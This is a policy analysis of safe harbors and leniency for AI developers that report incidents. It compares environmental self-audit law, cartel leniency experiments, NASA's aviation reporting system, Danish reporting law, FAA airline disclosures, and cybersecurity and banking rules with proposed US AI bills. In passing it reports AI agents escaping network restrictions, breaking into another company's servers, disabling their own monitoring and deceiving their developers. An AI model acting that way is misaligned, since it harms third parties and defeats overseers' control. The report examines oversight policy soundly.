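States with privilege laws or self-policing policies also inspected somewhat less. In theory, regulators should inspect less when companies report more. But if privilege doesn't lead companies to report more, a state that introduces it and then cuts inspections could end up knowing less than before.

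### Cartel leniency

Cartels are groups of companies that secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. In 1993 the US Justice Department strengthened its leniency policy for members who confess, which gave each member a stronger reason to confess first.

Leniency's effect on cartels is difficult to measure because nobody can count the cartels that authorities never find. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) explains why the large number of convictions since leniency was introduced, which governments often cite, is weak evidence that it works. Very generous leniency could produce many confessions and also encourage more companies to form cartels, since they know that confessing would greatly reduce their fines. An AI regulator that judged its policy by the number of reports it received would have the same problem.

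Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used discovered cartels to infer how leniency affects hidden ones. If leniency helps authorities detect cartels, discoveries should jump soon after a leniency reform. If it also deters companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall below their pre-reform level, because fewer cartels are left to find. Miller modeled this process and applied the model to every US cartel case over about 20 years. The sample contained 222 indictments from 1985 to 2005, according to Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*. The results were consistent with both better detection and more deterrence.

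The results of this approach depend on the model, and prosecutors' priorities and budgets also affect how many cartels they find. Bigoni and colleagues note that Brenner's similar analysis of the EU's 1996 leniency program found no significant increase in deterrence. Levenstein and Suslow assembled a much longer record of 524 cartels that US authorities prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. In their regressions on a subset of these cartels, the stronger leniency policy had no significant effect on how soon cartels broke up, though the results suggested that fewer cartels formed. They caution that the cartels aren't a random sample, because prosecutors selected all the cases.

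In the laboratory, researchers can observe every cartel. Bigoni and colleagues paired students to play the role of companies over many rounds and choose prices between 0 and 12. Each student earned 100 points if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if they colluded at 9. If one cheated by charging 7 while the other charged 9, the cheat earned 296 and the other earned 20. Two players formed a cartel whenever both agreed to discuss prices.

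Each participant played under one of four legal systems:

- **No enforcement.** Cartels were legal.
- **Fines.** The authority sometimes detected cartels and fined both members. Players could report their cartel but got no discount.
- **Leniency.** The first player to report escaped the fine.
- **Rewards.** A player who reported received money from the other player's fine.

Fines alone reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that still formed, because players used reports to punish partners who cheated, even though they were fined too. Leniency reduced the number of cartels further. Average prices were lower than with fines alone but no lower than without any enforcement, since the remaining cartels were more stable. Rewards brought prices down to the competitive level. Players still formed a few cartels, mostly to collect the reward at their partner's expense. Harrington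 (2012) reports that other experiments also generally found fewer cartels with leniency, and that some found higher prices in those that formed.

Another experiment is closer to a problem that AI developers face. A company that confesses to a cartel may escape the public fine but still owe its customers damages. Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues found that adding private damages led to fewer cartels but made those that formed more stable. Protecting the confessor from damages as well solved that problem. The €20 billion example suggested the same for a single company.

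Leniency works against cartels largely because several companies share a secret and each fears that another will confess first. When a developer has a near miss on its own servers, no other company shares the secret and could report it first. Developers could race to report if several of them used the same faulty test environment from one supplier, because the first to report it would expose the others. Employees can also create this pressure, and the experiment with rewards suggests that paying people who report could be powerful.

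### Murphy and Stranlund's disclosure experiment

Murphy and Stranlund directly tested the choice between reporting an accident and staying silent, in an experiment with 180 students. Each student chose a probability of an accident between 5 and 95 percent. A higher probability earned more money, because care is expensive. An accident cost the student nothing unless an audit discovered it. The chance of an audit was 60 percent and the fine was $2.50, so staying silent cost $1.50 on average.

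Every participant made this choice under seven sets of rules. In the baseline they couldn't report accidents. In three treatments they learned for free whether an accident had happened and could report it for a lower fine. In the other three they had to pay $0.20 to find out before they could report. The table shows Murphy and Stranlund's results. The numbers of accidents, audits and fines are estimates for all 180 participants, based on their choices.

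| Cost of finding out | Fine for reported accidents | Chose to report | Accidents | Audits | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no reporting | – | – | 91.7 | 108.0 | 55.0 |
| Free | $2.35 | 38 | 82.9 | 95.8 | 58.0 |
| Free | $1.50 | 79 | 91.2 | 82.1 | 72.1 |
| Free | $0.97 | 117 | 111.6 | 61.3 | 98.2 |
| $0.20 | $1.50 | 66 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 66.7 |
| $0.20 | $0.97 | 94 | 98.5 | 72.5 | 82.8 |
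| $0.20 | $0.60 | 134 | 118.7 | 51.0 | 109.3 |

When finding out was free and the fine for reporting equaled the average cost of not reporting, 79 participants chose to report. The number of accidents barely changed and the authority needed about a quarter fewer audits, as Kaplow and Shavell predicted. But when the fine fell to $0.97, accidents rose 22 percent above the baseline because people who planned to report took less care.

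The $0.20 charge reduced the number of participants who chose to report from 117 to 94 at a fine of $0.97, and from 79 to 66 at a fine of $1.50. Murphy and Stranlund calculated that, for a participant who cared only about average earnings, the authority would have to lower the fine from $1.50 to $0.97 to offset the charge. With that lower fine, accidents were about 7 percent above the baseline, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Participants who chose to report picked an average accident probability of 64 percent, compared with 45 percent for the others.

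Leniency therefore has a drawback when companies have to look for their own failures. AI developers have to do this, and their searches are less reliable than the one in the experiment, where paying $0.20 always revealed the right answer. Anthropic's first search, for example, missed a break-in.

Some participants didn't behave as the simple theory assumes. When the fine was $2.35, 38 people reported even though reporting cost much more on average than staying silent. Another 63 stayed silent when the fine was $0.97 and discovery was free, although reporting would have cost less. Attitudes to risk may explain both groups' choices, but Murphy and Stranlund couldn't test this.

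Conditions in the experiment favored reporting more than real conditions do. Participants committed themselves before they knew whether an accident had happened, while a company can first find out how serious the problem is. The authority always kept its promise of a lower fine, and nobody could sue. The chance of an audit was also high, at 60 percent. In 2001, inspectors visited only 3 percent of the hazardous-waste facilities in Stafford's study.

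### What carries over to AI developers

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that both the penalty for reporting and the chance of discovery affect whether companies report. Immunity increased disclosure in two of the environmental studies, lowering the cost of reporting did so in the laboratory, and most of the evidence suggests that inspections do too. An AI regulator that offers leniency but has no way to discover what companies hide should expect few reports, mostly about minor matters.

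All of this research concerns violations of fairly clear rules, though, such as failing to file waste records or fixing prices. Much of the risk evidence that AI developers hold concerns conduct that no rule forbids. If a test shows that a model can disable its own monitoring, the developer may not have broken any rule, in which case a regulator has no fine to reduce. Apart from the cartel experiment on private damages, these studies don't measure how the fear of lawsuits, bad publicity or stricter laws affects reporting.

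The finding that privilege doesn't increase disclosure may also not apply to evidence of AI risks. Polluters faced a definite penalty, so removing it was more useful to them than protecting their documents. A developer whose main worry is that a test result will turn up in a lawsuit might care more about limiting how others can use the document, but nobody has tested this.

AI also has too few companies for this kind of research. Stafford's data covered 631,000 facilities, of which only 325 disclosed, while there may be fewer than a dozen frontier developers. A new chief lawyer at one company could change the number of reports more than any reform. AI regulators also can't offer the same reward. The EPA can skip a visit to one factory among thousands, but the AI Office would be reckless to stop watching OpenAI for a year because it had reported a minor incident.

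However, reports of minor problems might be more valuable in AI than in environmental regulation. A late waste form does little to predict whether a tank will leak, but the message board that OpenAI staff noticed in May was an early sign of the behavior behind the July break-in. Because AI has no settled standards for which signs matter, a regulator could learn a lot from events that a company considers trivial, provided it had the staff to read the reports.

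Some of the Audit Policy's conditions would work badly if an AI regulator copied them:

- **No relief for findings from legally required tests.** The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing. A developer that discovered a danger through those tests would get no discount, while one that discovered it through extra, voluntary tests could.
- **Paying back the savings.** The EPA can estimate what a factory saved by skipping a test. It's much harder to say what a developer gained by running an AI agent with weak monitoring, since the benefit might be a few weeks' lead over a rival.
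- **A deadline that starts with any employee's reasonable belief.** This works when employees know what a violation looks like, which OpenAI's missed warnings suggest AI staff often don't.

Anthropic's July disclosure would have met several of the conditions, including systematic discovery and prompt reporting. OpenAI would probably have failed the requirement to report the violation before others could discover it.

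Researchers may also find it hard to learn whether an AI safe harbor works. Stafford used a freedom-of-information request to get the names of facilities that had self-reported, then matched them with EPA inspection records. The public-records exemptions in the three state AI laws would prevent outsiders from using the same method to check whether AI developers that report get better treatment.

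## Confidential reporting in aviation, cybersecurity and banking

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine airlines and suspend pilots' licenses, but it also needs airlines and pilots to admit their mistakes. An AI regulator faces much the same problem, which the FAA has been working on since the 1960s. The FAA settled on having another agency collect reports from individuals. Airlines report to the FAA itself, which waives the penalty if they meet certain conditions. US cybersecurity and banking laws protect companies in other ways, mainly by restricting what officials and courts can do with the information.

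### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

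In May 1975 the FAA started its own reporting program. It offered to waive discipline for people who promptly reported an incident and for anyone else involved, except in cases such as accidents, crimes and gross negligence. It also promised not to use the reports against the people who filed them. But many people in aviation had misgivings about giving such sensitive information to an enforcement agency, according to *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* by Reynard, who later directed the system that replaced the program.

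Pilots had good reason to doubt the FAA. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, describes an earlier study of near collisions between aircraft, in which many participants believed that the FAA had manipulated their data or left some of it out. In 1968 the FAA also began offering immunity to people who reported near misses, but it withdrew the offer after about a year and then received so few reports that it abandoned the scheme. This is the commitment problem from the economic models. Pilots were still suspicious years later, when the FAA made a new and apparently sincere promise.

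The FAA then asked NASA to take over. NASA researched human error in flight and had no power to regulate or punish anyone. The main pilots' and controllers' organisations agreed to recommend the new system after the FAA agreed to keep the names of airlines and the makes of aircraft out of the database. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976, and the FAA paid for most of it.

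Reports rose roughly tenfold under NASA, according to Eisenbraun. The FAA had already offered a similar waiver in 1975, so leniency alone can't explain the increase. NASA's independence probably mattered a great deal. But the new system also had stronger guarantees of anonymity and the support of the pilots' organisations, and nobody can separate their effects.

### The life of a report

A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant can report online or by post. The top of the form is a detachable strip with the person's name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and Reynard describe what happens next:

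1. Two analysts, usually former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days.
2. If the report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department with the name attached. Reports of accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, also with the name. In both cases the reporter loses all protection, and NASA tells them so.
3. If the report reveals a hazard that somebody should fix, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it.
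4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to ask for more detail.
5. NASA removes everything that could identify the people or companies involved and returns the strip, stamped with the date, to the reporter as proof of filing.
6. Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

The reporter gets two protections. The first is an FAA regulation that bars the agency from using these reports, or any information derived from them, in enforcement, except for information about crimes and accidents. Because it covers derived information, the regulation is stronger than a rule against quoting the report. No current AI law has a similar restriction.

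The other protection is a waiver that applies when the FAA learns of the violation from somebody else. The FAA can still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a license if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was the person's first in five years. The person must also have filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

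Suppose a pilot climbs 500 feet above the assigned altitude, and the controller tells the FAA. That evening, the pilot sends NASA a report explaining that a confusing display caused the error. The FAA investigates without seeing the report and finds a violation. The pilot avoids a suspension by producing the stamped strip that proves the report was filed. If the same pilot makes and reports the same mistake two years later, the FAA can impose a suspension, but it still can't use either report to prove its case.

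#### The fight over the waiver

The original waiver was more generous. It covered everyone involved in an incident if any one of them had reported it, regardless of their past violations. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. Bond said that in 1976 and 1977 the waiver had stopped 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots, while the FAA had completed 324. He also said one airline was handing out blank forms and telling its pilots to file one whenever they might have broken a rule.

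John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, found that about 28 percent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed, and that another 40 percent involved shortcomings in the FAA's equipment or procedures. Most of the lost enforcement therefore had little to do with the waiver. The two sides compromised on roughly the present conditions, and the FAA wrote its promise not to use the reports into its regulations.

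Reynard thought that the broad waiver would eventually have been abolished, along with the reporting system, because the public also wanted effective enforcement. That seems plausible, since a protection that lets repeat offenders avoid penalties even when others witnessed their violations is hard to defend after an accident. The narrower version of the waiver has lasted 47 years.

Reynard also judged that such a system might start without a waiver but would need the use restriction. The environmental studies suggested nearly the opposite, since immunity increased disclosure and privilege for documents did not. The likely reason is that a polluter has to report to the agency that will fine it, so keeping the documents out of court doesn't solve its main problem. A pilot's name never reaches the FAA through NASA, so confidentiality alone removes most of the danger of reporting. A developer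 that reports to California or the European Commission is, like the polluter, reporting to an authority that can fine it.

#### Volumes and results

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at more than 2.3 million and says that the monthly number now generally exceeds 10,000. The monthly figure is slightly high for early 2026, when NASA received 8,846 reports in February and, according to its *CALLBACK*, 9,881 in April.

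NASA sent 52 alerts in April, or about one for every 190 reports it received that month. It can't order anyone to act on them, but people often do. In the 1970s, for example, a controller near Las Vegas assigned a pilot an altitude of 3,500 feet on a dark night, in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA, which had now received two reports of this kind, told the FAA, and the FAA changed the procedures. In 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that marked closed pavement, after NASA passed on a warning that pilots could mistake the area for a taxiway.

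Reynard admitted that the staff couldn't define a trivial report, because one that looks minor on its own may be part of a pattern. NASA's analysts can recognize patterns partly because they receive so many reports, and it's unclear whether a dozen AI developers would produce enough reports for this.

The system has limits even in aviation. NASA doesn't investigate incidents, and its analysts may not contact other people to check a report. NASA also warns against treating voluntary reports as a representative sample. Reports fell 39 percent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but this was almost certainly because the pandemic had grounded many aircraft, and it doesn't show an equal improvement in safety.

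Removing names would also protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes, so an anonymous report could have come from any of them. A report that 1,200 agents had found a message board during a hacking test would identify OpenAI even without its name. A copy of NASA's system, which excludes crimes and accidents, could have accepted OpenAI's warnings from May and June 2026, but it might have excluded the Hugging Face break-in.

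### Denmark's 2001 law

Denmark's reporting system gave pilots little protection in the 1990s, because newspapers could request their reports and prosecutors could use them. In *Learning from Incidents*, Christensen (2007), who worked for the aviation authority, writes that the authority had to release the contents of reports in 1997 under the freedom of information act, and that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. The drop is good evidence that publicity can discourage reporting, although two years of data can't rule out other causes.

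In 2000 the chairman of the controllers' association described the problem on national television, and parliament changed the law the next year. The new system is mandatory, confidential and non-punitive at once. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) sets out the main terms:

- Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report, and can be fined for failing to.
- Anyone who reports within 72 hours is safe from prosecution and discipline over the incident, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.
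- The reports are exempt from the freedom of information act, and revealing a reporter's identity is itself an offence.
- An employer can still retrain people or take them off duty for safety reasons, but not as a punishment.

If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected only by reporting it too. As with cartels, each person who knows about the event has a reason to come forward before the others expose it. Controllers also lose an excuse for silence, because they have a duty to report and can be punished for hiding a mistake but not for one they report. Under the AI laws, a developer can be punished both for a mistake and for hiding it.

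Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year of confidential reporting, compared with 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group on aviation safety. Reports of aircraft getting too close to each other, which are comparable across the two years, roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. The 15 earlier reports were apparently all of this kind, so most of the increase came from smaller problems that controllers hadn't reported at all before.

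Pilots' reports rose by more than 75 percent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003), and the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. The total then held steady, averaging about 3,700 a year up to early 2007. Denmark introduced the duty to report and the protections for reporters together, so these figures can't show how much each contributed.

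More reports don't necessarily mean more safety. If controllers start reporting events they used to keep quiet, the count will rise even if the danger hasn't changed. The extra reports help only if somebody studies them and changes something. Denmark's figures for private pilots who strayed onto runways show how a count can mislead. Reports rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, after the authority ran a campaign about the problem, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. Christensen reads this as a gradual improvement, which may be right, since the authority had traced much of the problem to one airport with a complicated layout. But the jump in 2003 probably reflects greater awareness, and some of the later fall could be due to pilots losing interest in reporting.

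### When airlines report themselves

An airline has more in common with a frontier developer than a pilot does. It is a company with lawyers, competitors and shareholders, and the regulator knows exactly who it is. Since 1990 the FAA has let airlines escape fines by disclosing their own violations. Its guidance sets five main conditions:

- The airline told the FAA as soon as it found the violation, and before the FAA learned of it some other way.
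- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't suggest that the airline was unfit to operate.
- The airline stopped the violation immediately.
- It has made, or is making, a comprehensive fix that satisfies the FAA.

The program resembles the penalty reductions for pollution violations, except that the FAA supervises each airline closely for years. This should help inspectors judge whether an airline has really fixed a problem, but it also gives them time to become friends with the people they inspect.

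#### Southwest Airlines

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to inspect older 737s regularly for cracks. On 14 March 2007 Southwest Airlines found that it had missed these inspections on 46 aircraft and told its main FAA maintenance inspector the next day.

The inspector should have made sure that Southwest grounded the planes, but he encouraged the airline to file a formal disclosure, which would let it avoid any penalty. The FAA accepted the disclosure on 19 March. Southwest incorrectly stated that it had by then inspected or grounded every affected aircraft. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) found that the planes made 1,451 flights in the eight days after Southwest first notified the FAA, carrying an estimated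 145,000 passengers. When the airline finally inspected the planes, five had cracks.

The disclosure program had therefore made things worse in one respect. The paperwork gave an official appearance of compliance to planes that were still breaking the rule. The audit also found problems that went well beyond one inspector:

- Southwest had violated four safety directives eight times since December 2006, and the FAA kept accepting its disclosures without checking that it had fixed the underlying problem.
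- The same inspector could both accept a disclosure and close the case, with no review by a manager.
- The Southwest manager who handled disclosures had previously worked for that inspector at the FAA, and had moved to the airline in just two weeks.
- FAA inspectors hadn't reviewed Southwest's system for complying with safety directives since 1999. At the time of the disclosure, they hadn't carried out 21 key inspections for at least five years.
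- An FAA inspector who had raised concerns since 2003 lost his oversight duties for five months after an anonymous complaint, which nobody ever substantiated. The inspector who let the planes fly was merely transferred.

The missed inspections are particularly relevant to AI. Stafford found that regulators inspected polluters less after the polluters made disclosures, a policy the economic models support. At Southwest, the FAA relied on disclosures while its own checks lapsed, so it couldn't tell that the disclosures weren't leading to repairs. An AI regulator with a few dozen technical staff could easily let its own checks lapse too if a developer sends it regular, well-written reports.

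#### Reforms and relapse

The FAA proposed to fine Southwest more than $10 million, so the accepted disclosure didn't protect the airline in the end. The FAA also agreed to most of the auditors' eight recommendations. Managers would review disclosures before accepting or closing them, inspectors would verify repairs, and headquarters would get warnings of overdue inspections. Inspectors who joined an airline they had overseen would have to wait a period, such as two years, before dealing with the FAA on its behalf.

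The FAA rejected a proposal to rotate supervisors regularly and only partly accepted one for an independent office to investigate employees' safety concerns. An expert panel agreed with the FAA on both (Stimpson, Babbitt and colleagues, 2008, *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation*). The panel argued that long experience with one airline is valuable, and that outside teams could review offices whose managers had stayed in place for years. Congress nevertheless created an independent office in 2012.

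Stimpson and colleagues wanted to keep the disclosure programs. Fatal accidents had become so rare that further progress depended on learning from earlier warning signs, which often only the people involved knew about. But they warned that abuse would end the programs. The spring of 2008 had already shown that relying on a regulator's leniency is risky, because it can end quickly. Days after Congress held a hearing on Southwest, tougher FAA checks led American Airlines to ground more than 350 planes and cancel 3,100 flights.

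The reforms also didn't fix the underlying problem. A later FAA report, described in AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines*, confirmed many new complaints from whistleblowers. Inspectors had found Southwest intimidating, the airline had failed to properly certify 88 planes bought overseas, and senior FAA officials had interfered with the office that oversaw it between 2018 and 2020.

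The rule that a violation must stop at once would be valuable for AI if someone enforced it. After OpenAI rebuilt its compromised server in July 2026, its agents soon got back on the internet. If a regulator had accepted a report about the server without checking the repair, it would have forgiven OpenAI for a problem that was about to get much worse.

### Cybersecurity laws

Two US laws protect companies that share information about cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers voluntary sharing of technical details, such as the address an attack came from or the software flaw it used. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies in important sectors to report serious incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours.

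| | 2015 act | 2022 act |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Nobody can sue over the act of sharing | Nobody can sue over the act of reporting, and litigants can't obtain the report or use it as evidence |
| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Use by regulators | Not to regulate a company's lawful activities | Not to regulate the company, if the information came solely from the report |
| Legal privilege | Sharing doesn't waive it | Reporting doesn't waive it |

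The 2022 act offers the broadest protection for company reports of any law discussed so far. It binds state as well as federal regulators, except those that let companies use the CISA report to meet the regulator's own reporting rules. It also keeps the report itself out of private lawsuits, though the facts remain open to discovery. A hacked customer who sues can't get the report to CISA, but can demand the server logs and engineers' emails from the time.

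Legal protection hasn't guaranteed participation. The 2015 act led to a free government service for exchanging threat data automatically. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the service fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. The protections didn't change during that period, so something else drove the fall. The figure excludes data that companies share through private industry groups.

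The status of both laws is uncertain. The 2015 act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026, so a developer's lawyers would have to confirm a further renewal before relying on it after that date. Information shared while the act was in force stays protected. The duty to report under the 2022 act begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations. It then missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved the target to May 2026. It's unclear whether the final rule is now in force.

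#### What an AI developer could use

A frontier developer could use the 2015 act, if it is in force, to share a narrow part of its risk evidence. Any private company can use the act, which covers details such as the flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited in another firm's server software. To be protected from lawsuits when sharing with the federal government, the developer would generally have to use the Department of Homeland Security's official channel, and an informal call to the White House would not qualify.

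But Congress wrote the act for victims of attacks and the people who help them, and it is poorly suited to cases where the company's own agents are the attackers. Hugging Face couldn't sue OpenAI for sharing the technical details, but could still sue it for the break-in. The limit on regulators covers only "lawful" activities, which an unauthorized intrusion may not be. The government may also use shared information to investigate and prosecute computer crimes.

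The 2022 act has a similar gap because it covers incidents that a company suffers. Hugging Face would therefore be the natural company to report the July breach, though OpenAI might qualify to report the separate attack by its agents on its own research systems. Neither law would do much to protect a test result that suggests a model could help build a biological weapon, or a finding that it deceives its developers, unless that evidence also described a threat to a computer system. The two laws also don't bind the European Commission.

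### Bank supervision

Banks have much less choice about what their regulator learns. US supervisors assign teams of examiners to the largest banks for years at a time. These examiners often have desks inside the bank, and the law entitles them to see its records. Anthropic compared METR to these resident examiners, but a bank can't end the arrangement or redact what the examiners write.

Most of what bank examiners find leads to a private instruction to fix something rather than a fine. Examination reports, ratings and related correspondence are confidential supervisory information, which belongs to the regulator. A bank generally can't publish it or show it to outsiders without permission. Litigants normally have to ask the regulator for it, though courts can order disclosure if the need is great enough. This secrecy makes it less risky for a bank to be candid, since customers might withdraw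 their money if they learned of every weakness. But the supervisor can still use everything it sees to punish the bank.

Secrecy also hides the supervisor's failures. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Depositors and investors didn't know about them. Examiners had found many of the important problems but hadn't made the bank fix them in time, and no outsider could press them to act. An AI regulator that received candid reports in complete secrecy could fail in the same way.

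A company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to a government agency normally risks losing the privilege against everyone else, and most US appeals courts that have considered the question have refused to make an exception. Congress made one for banks in 2006. If a bank's lawyers write a memo on why its software overcharged 20,000 customers, the bank can give the memo to its supervisor, who can read it and act on it. The customers' lawyers still can't demand the memo on the ground that the bank waived privilege by sharing it.

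The three state AI laws don't appear to contain such a rule. So a developer whose lawyers lead the investigation of an escaped agent has good reason to give the state only the basic facts and withhold its analysis of what went wrong.

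## Proposed protections and the objections to them

Proposals to protect AI developers that report problems rest on a bargain. The developer knows in advance how officials will treat its report, and it learns from other companies' failures. In return, the public gets earlier warning of dangers, and officials can write rules that address problems that actually occur.

Developers could benefit a lot from these lessons. An outside firm's faulty setup left Anthropic's models connected to the internet, and any other client of that firm with the same setup would want to know. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already agreed to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they use the agreement. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists further uses for incident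 reports, such as checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurance.

### Proposals from researchers

Besides its safe harbor for companies that report their own violations, *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices. It adds that these must not create a liability gap, in which nobody is responsible for harm. Protecting auditors is useful because an auditor who fears a lawsuit may soften a bad finding, but it does little for a developer deciding whether to give the auditor access.

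GovAI recommends that lawmakers pilot safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports, while also giving developers much broader duties. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. They would also have to preserve specified data, plan repairs and accept independent investigations of sufficiently serious events. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how much leniency to offer, and the laboratory evidence suggests that too much makes people careless.

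GovAI also recommends more reliable attribution of AI agents, which would make it riskier for developers to stay silent. The researchers who exposed the German wiki relied partly on account names that happened to mention OpenAI. If victims could always tell whose agent had attacked them, developers would have a better reason to report first.

However, independent investigations could discourage some reports. When METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI helped choose the questions. Investigators in a compulsory inquiry could ask about missed warnings and weak safeguards, which would make the inquiry more useful to the public but riskier for the company. GovAI's limit to serious events helps, but a developer needs to know in advance which near misses count as serious.

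The pooled, anonymous reports that Arnold and Llerena suggest would suit statistics on minor events better than serious near misses. For example, six developers might jointly report that their agents got past network restrictions 140 times in three months, and that faulty test environments caused 50 of those cases. This would show regulators a common problem without exposing the company that searched its logs most thoroughly. However, a regulator couldn't use the figures to check a particular repair, and a striking case would still reveal which developer it came from.

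They also suggest that when quick reporting would interfere with fixing a problem, the law could require only a simple notice at first. The company would give the full account after resolving the problem or when officials asked for it. This would reduce the risk of confident early explanations like the one Anthropic published in July and later withdrew.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, modeled partly on NASA's aviation reporting system and partly on a public list of software flaws. Even if a restriction limits how officials can use a report, an official who reads it can't forget it, and may know exactly which records to demand next. If the report goes to a neutral recipient and the official who brings cases never sees it, the company doesn't have to trust that official to ignore it. But a neutral recipient needs some way to make a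 company act on a warning.

### What the federal texts offer

Congress has not enacted any of the federal proposals below, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*). The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed on 23 July with sponsors from both parties, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

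Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September. They had published no text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described its reported terms. The talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Politico reported in October that Anthropic had pitched its own confidential draft to lawmakers. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) set out its plan in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*.

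| Proposal | Form | Near misses | Protection for a developer that reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill | Reportable if luck prevented serious harm | Use restriction, preserved legal privilege, exemption from public-records requests |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | No separate category | Limited access to reports; no use restriction or lower penalty in the reporting section |
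| Senate draft | Unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's draft | Confidential | Unknown | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Not mentioned in the announcement | None mentioned in the announcement |
| ARI's blueprint | Policy proposal | No separate category | No penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, in filings about automated AI research |

#### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has the strongest protection of the six. Developers would report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days. In a case against the developer, the report "may not be received in evidence, subjected to discovery, or otherwise used". Federal, state and local governments couldn't use the information "to regulate, or to bring an enforcement action against" the developer. Sharing a privileged document with the Commerce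 Department wouldn't waive the privilege, so lawyers could more safely hand over their analysis.

The bill has three exceptions:

- Agencies may use the information to prevent or respond to a risk to national security or public safety.
- The government may use it to enforce the reporting duty itself.
- The developer remains liable if others can prove the case from "information obtained independently of the report".

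The safety exception is necessary, because no agency should have to ignore a warning about an imminent attack. But it is broad enough that an official could use it to justify many restrictions. The exception for independent evidence leaves server logs and ordinary engineering emails open to investigators. The bill protects supporting material only if the company created it solely to prepare or submit the report.

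This protection would have done little for OpenAI in the California case. Bonta drew on OpenAI's public reports and on answers to his own investigators, neither of which would count as a report to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill could also encourage secrecy. If a company published on its website what it had reported to the department, a plaintiff could quote the web page. The company's lawyers would therefore advise it to file the report and publish nothing. Congress could fix this by extending the protection to public statements that repeat what the company has reported.

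The bill's confidentiality protections also have a weak point. The Secretary has 48 hours to tell ten congressional leaders and committee heads about reports of imminent or ongoing serious harm. Restrictions on how information can be used still apply when the Secretary shares it with another agency, but the bill has no similar rule for Congress.

The bill defines a near miss fairly narrowly. The harm must have been reasonably likely and serious, and something other than the developer's own safeguards must have prevented it. If an agent reaches a power company's network and the developer's monitoring shuts it down, the event isn't a near miss. The developer may still have to report it, because the bill separately covers attempts to get unauthorized access or circumvent safeguards. OpenAI's warnings of May and June 2026 would probably have fallen under that provision.

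#### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have covered the Hugging Face breach more clearly than the state laws did. It counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm.

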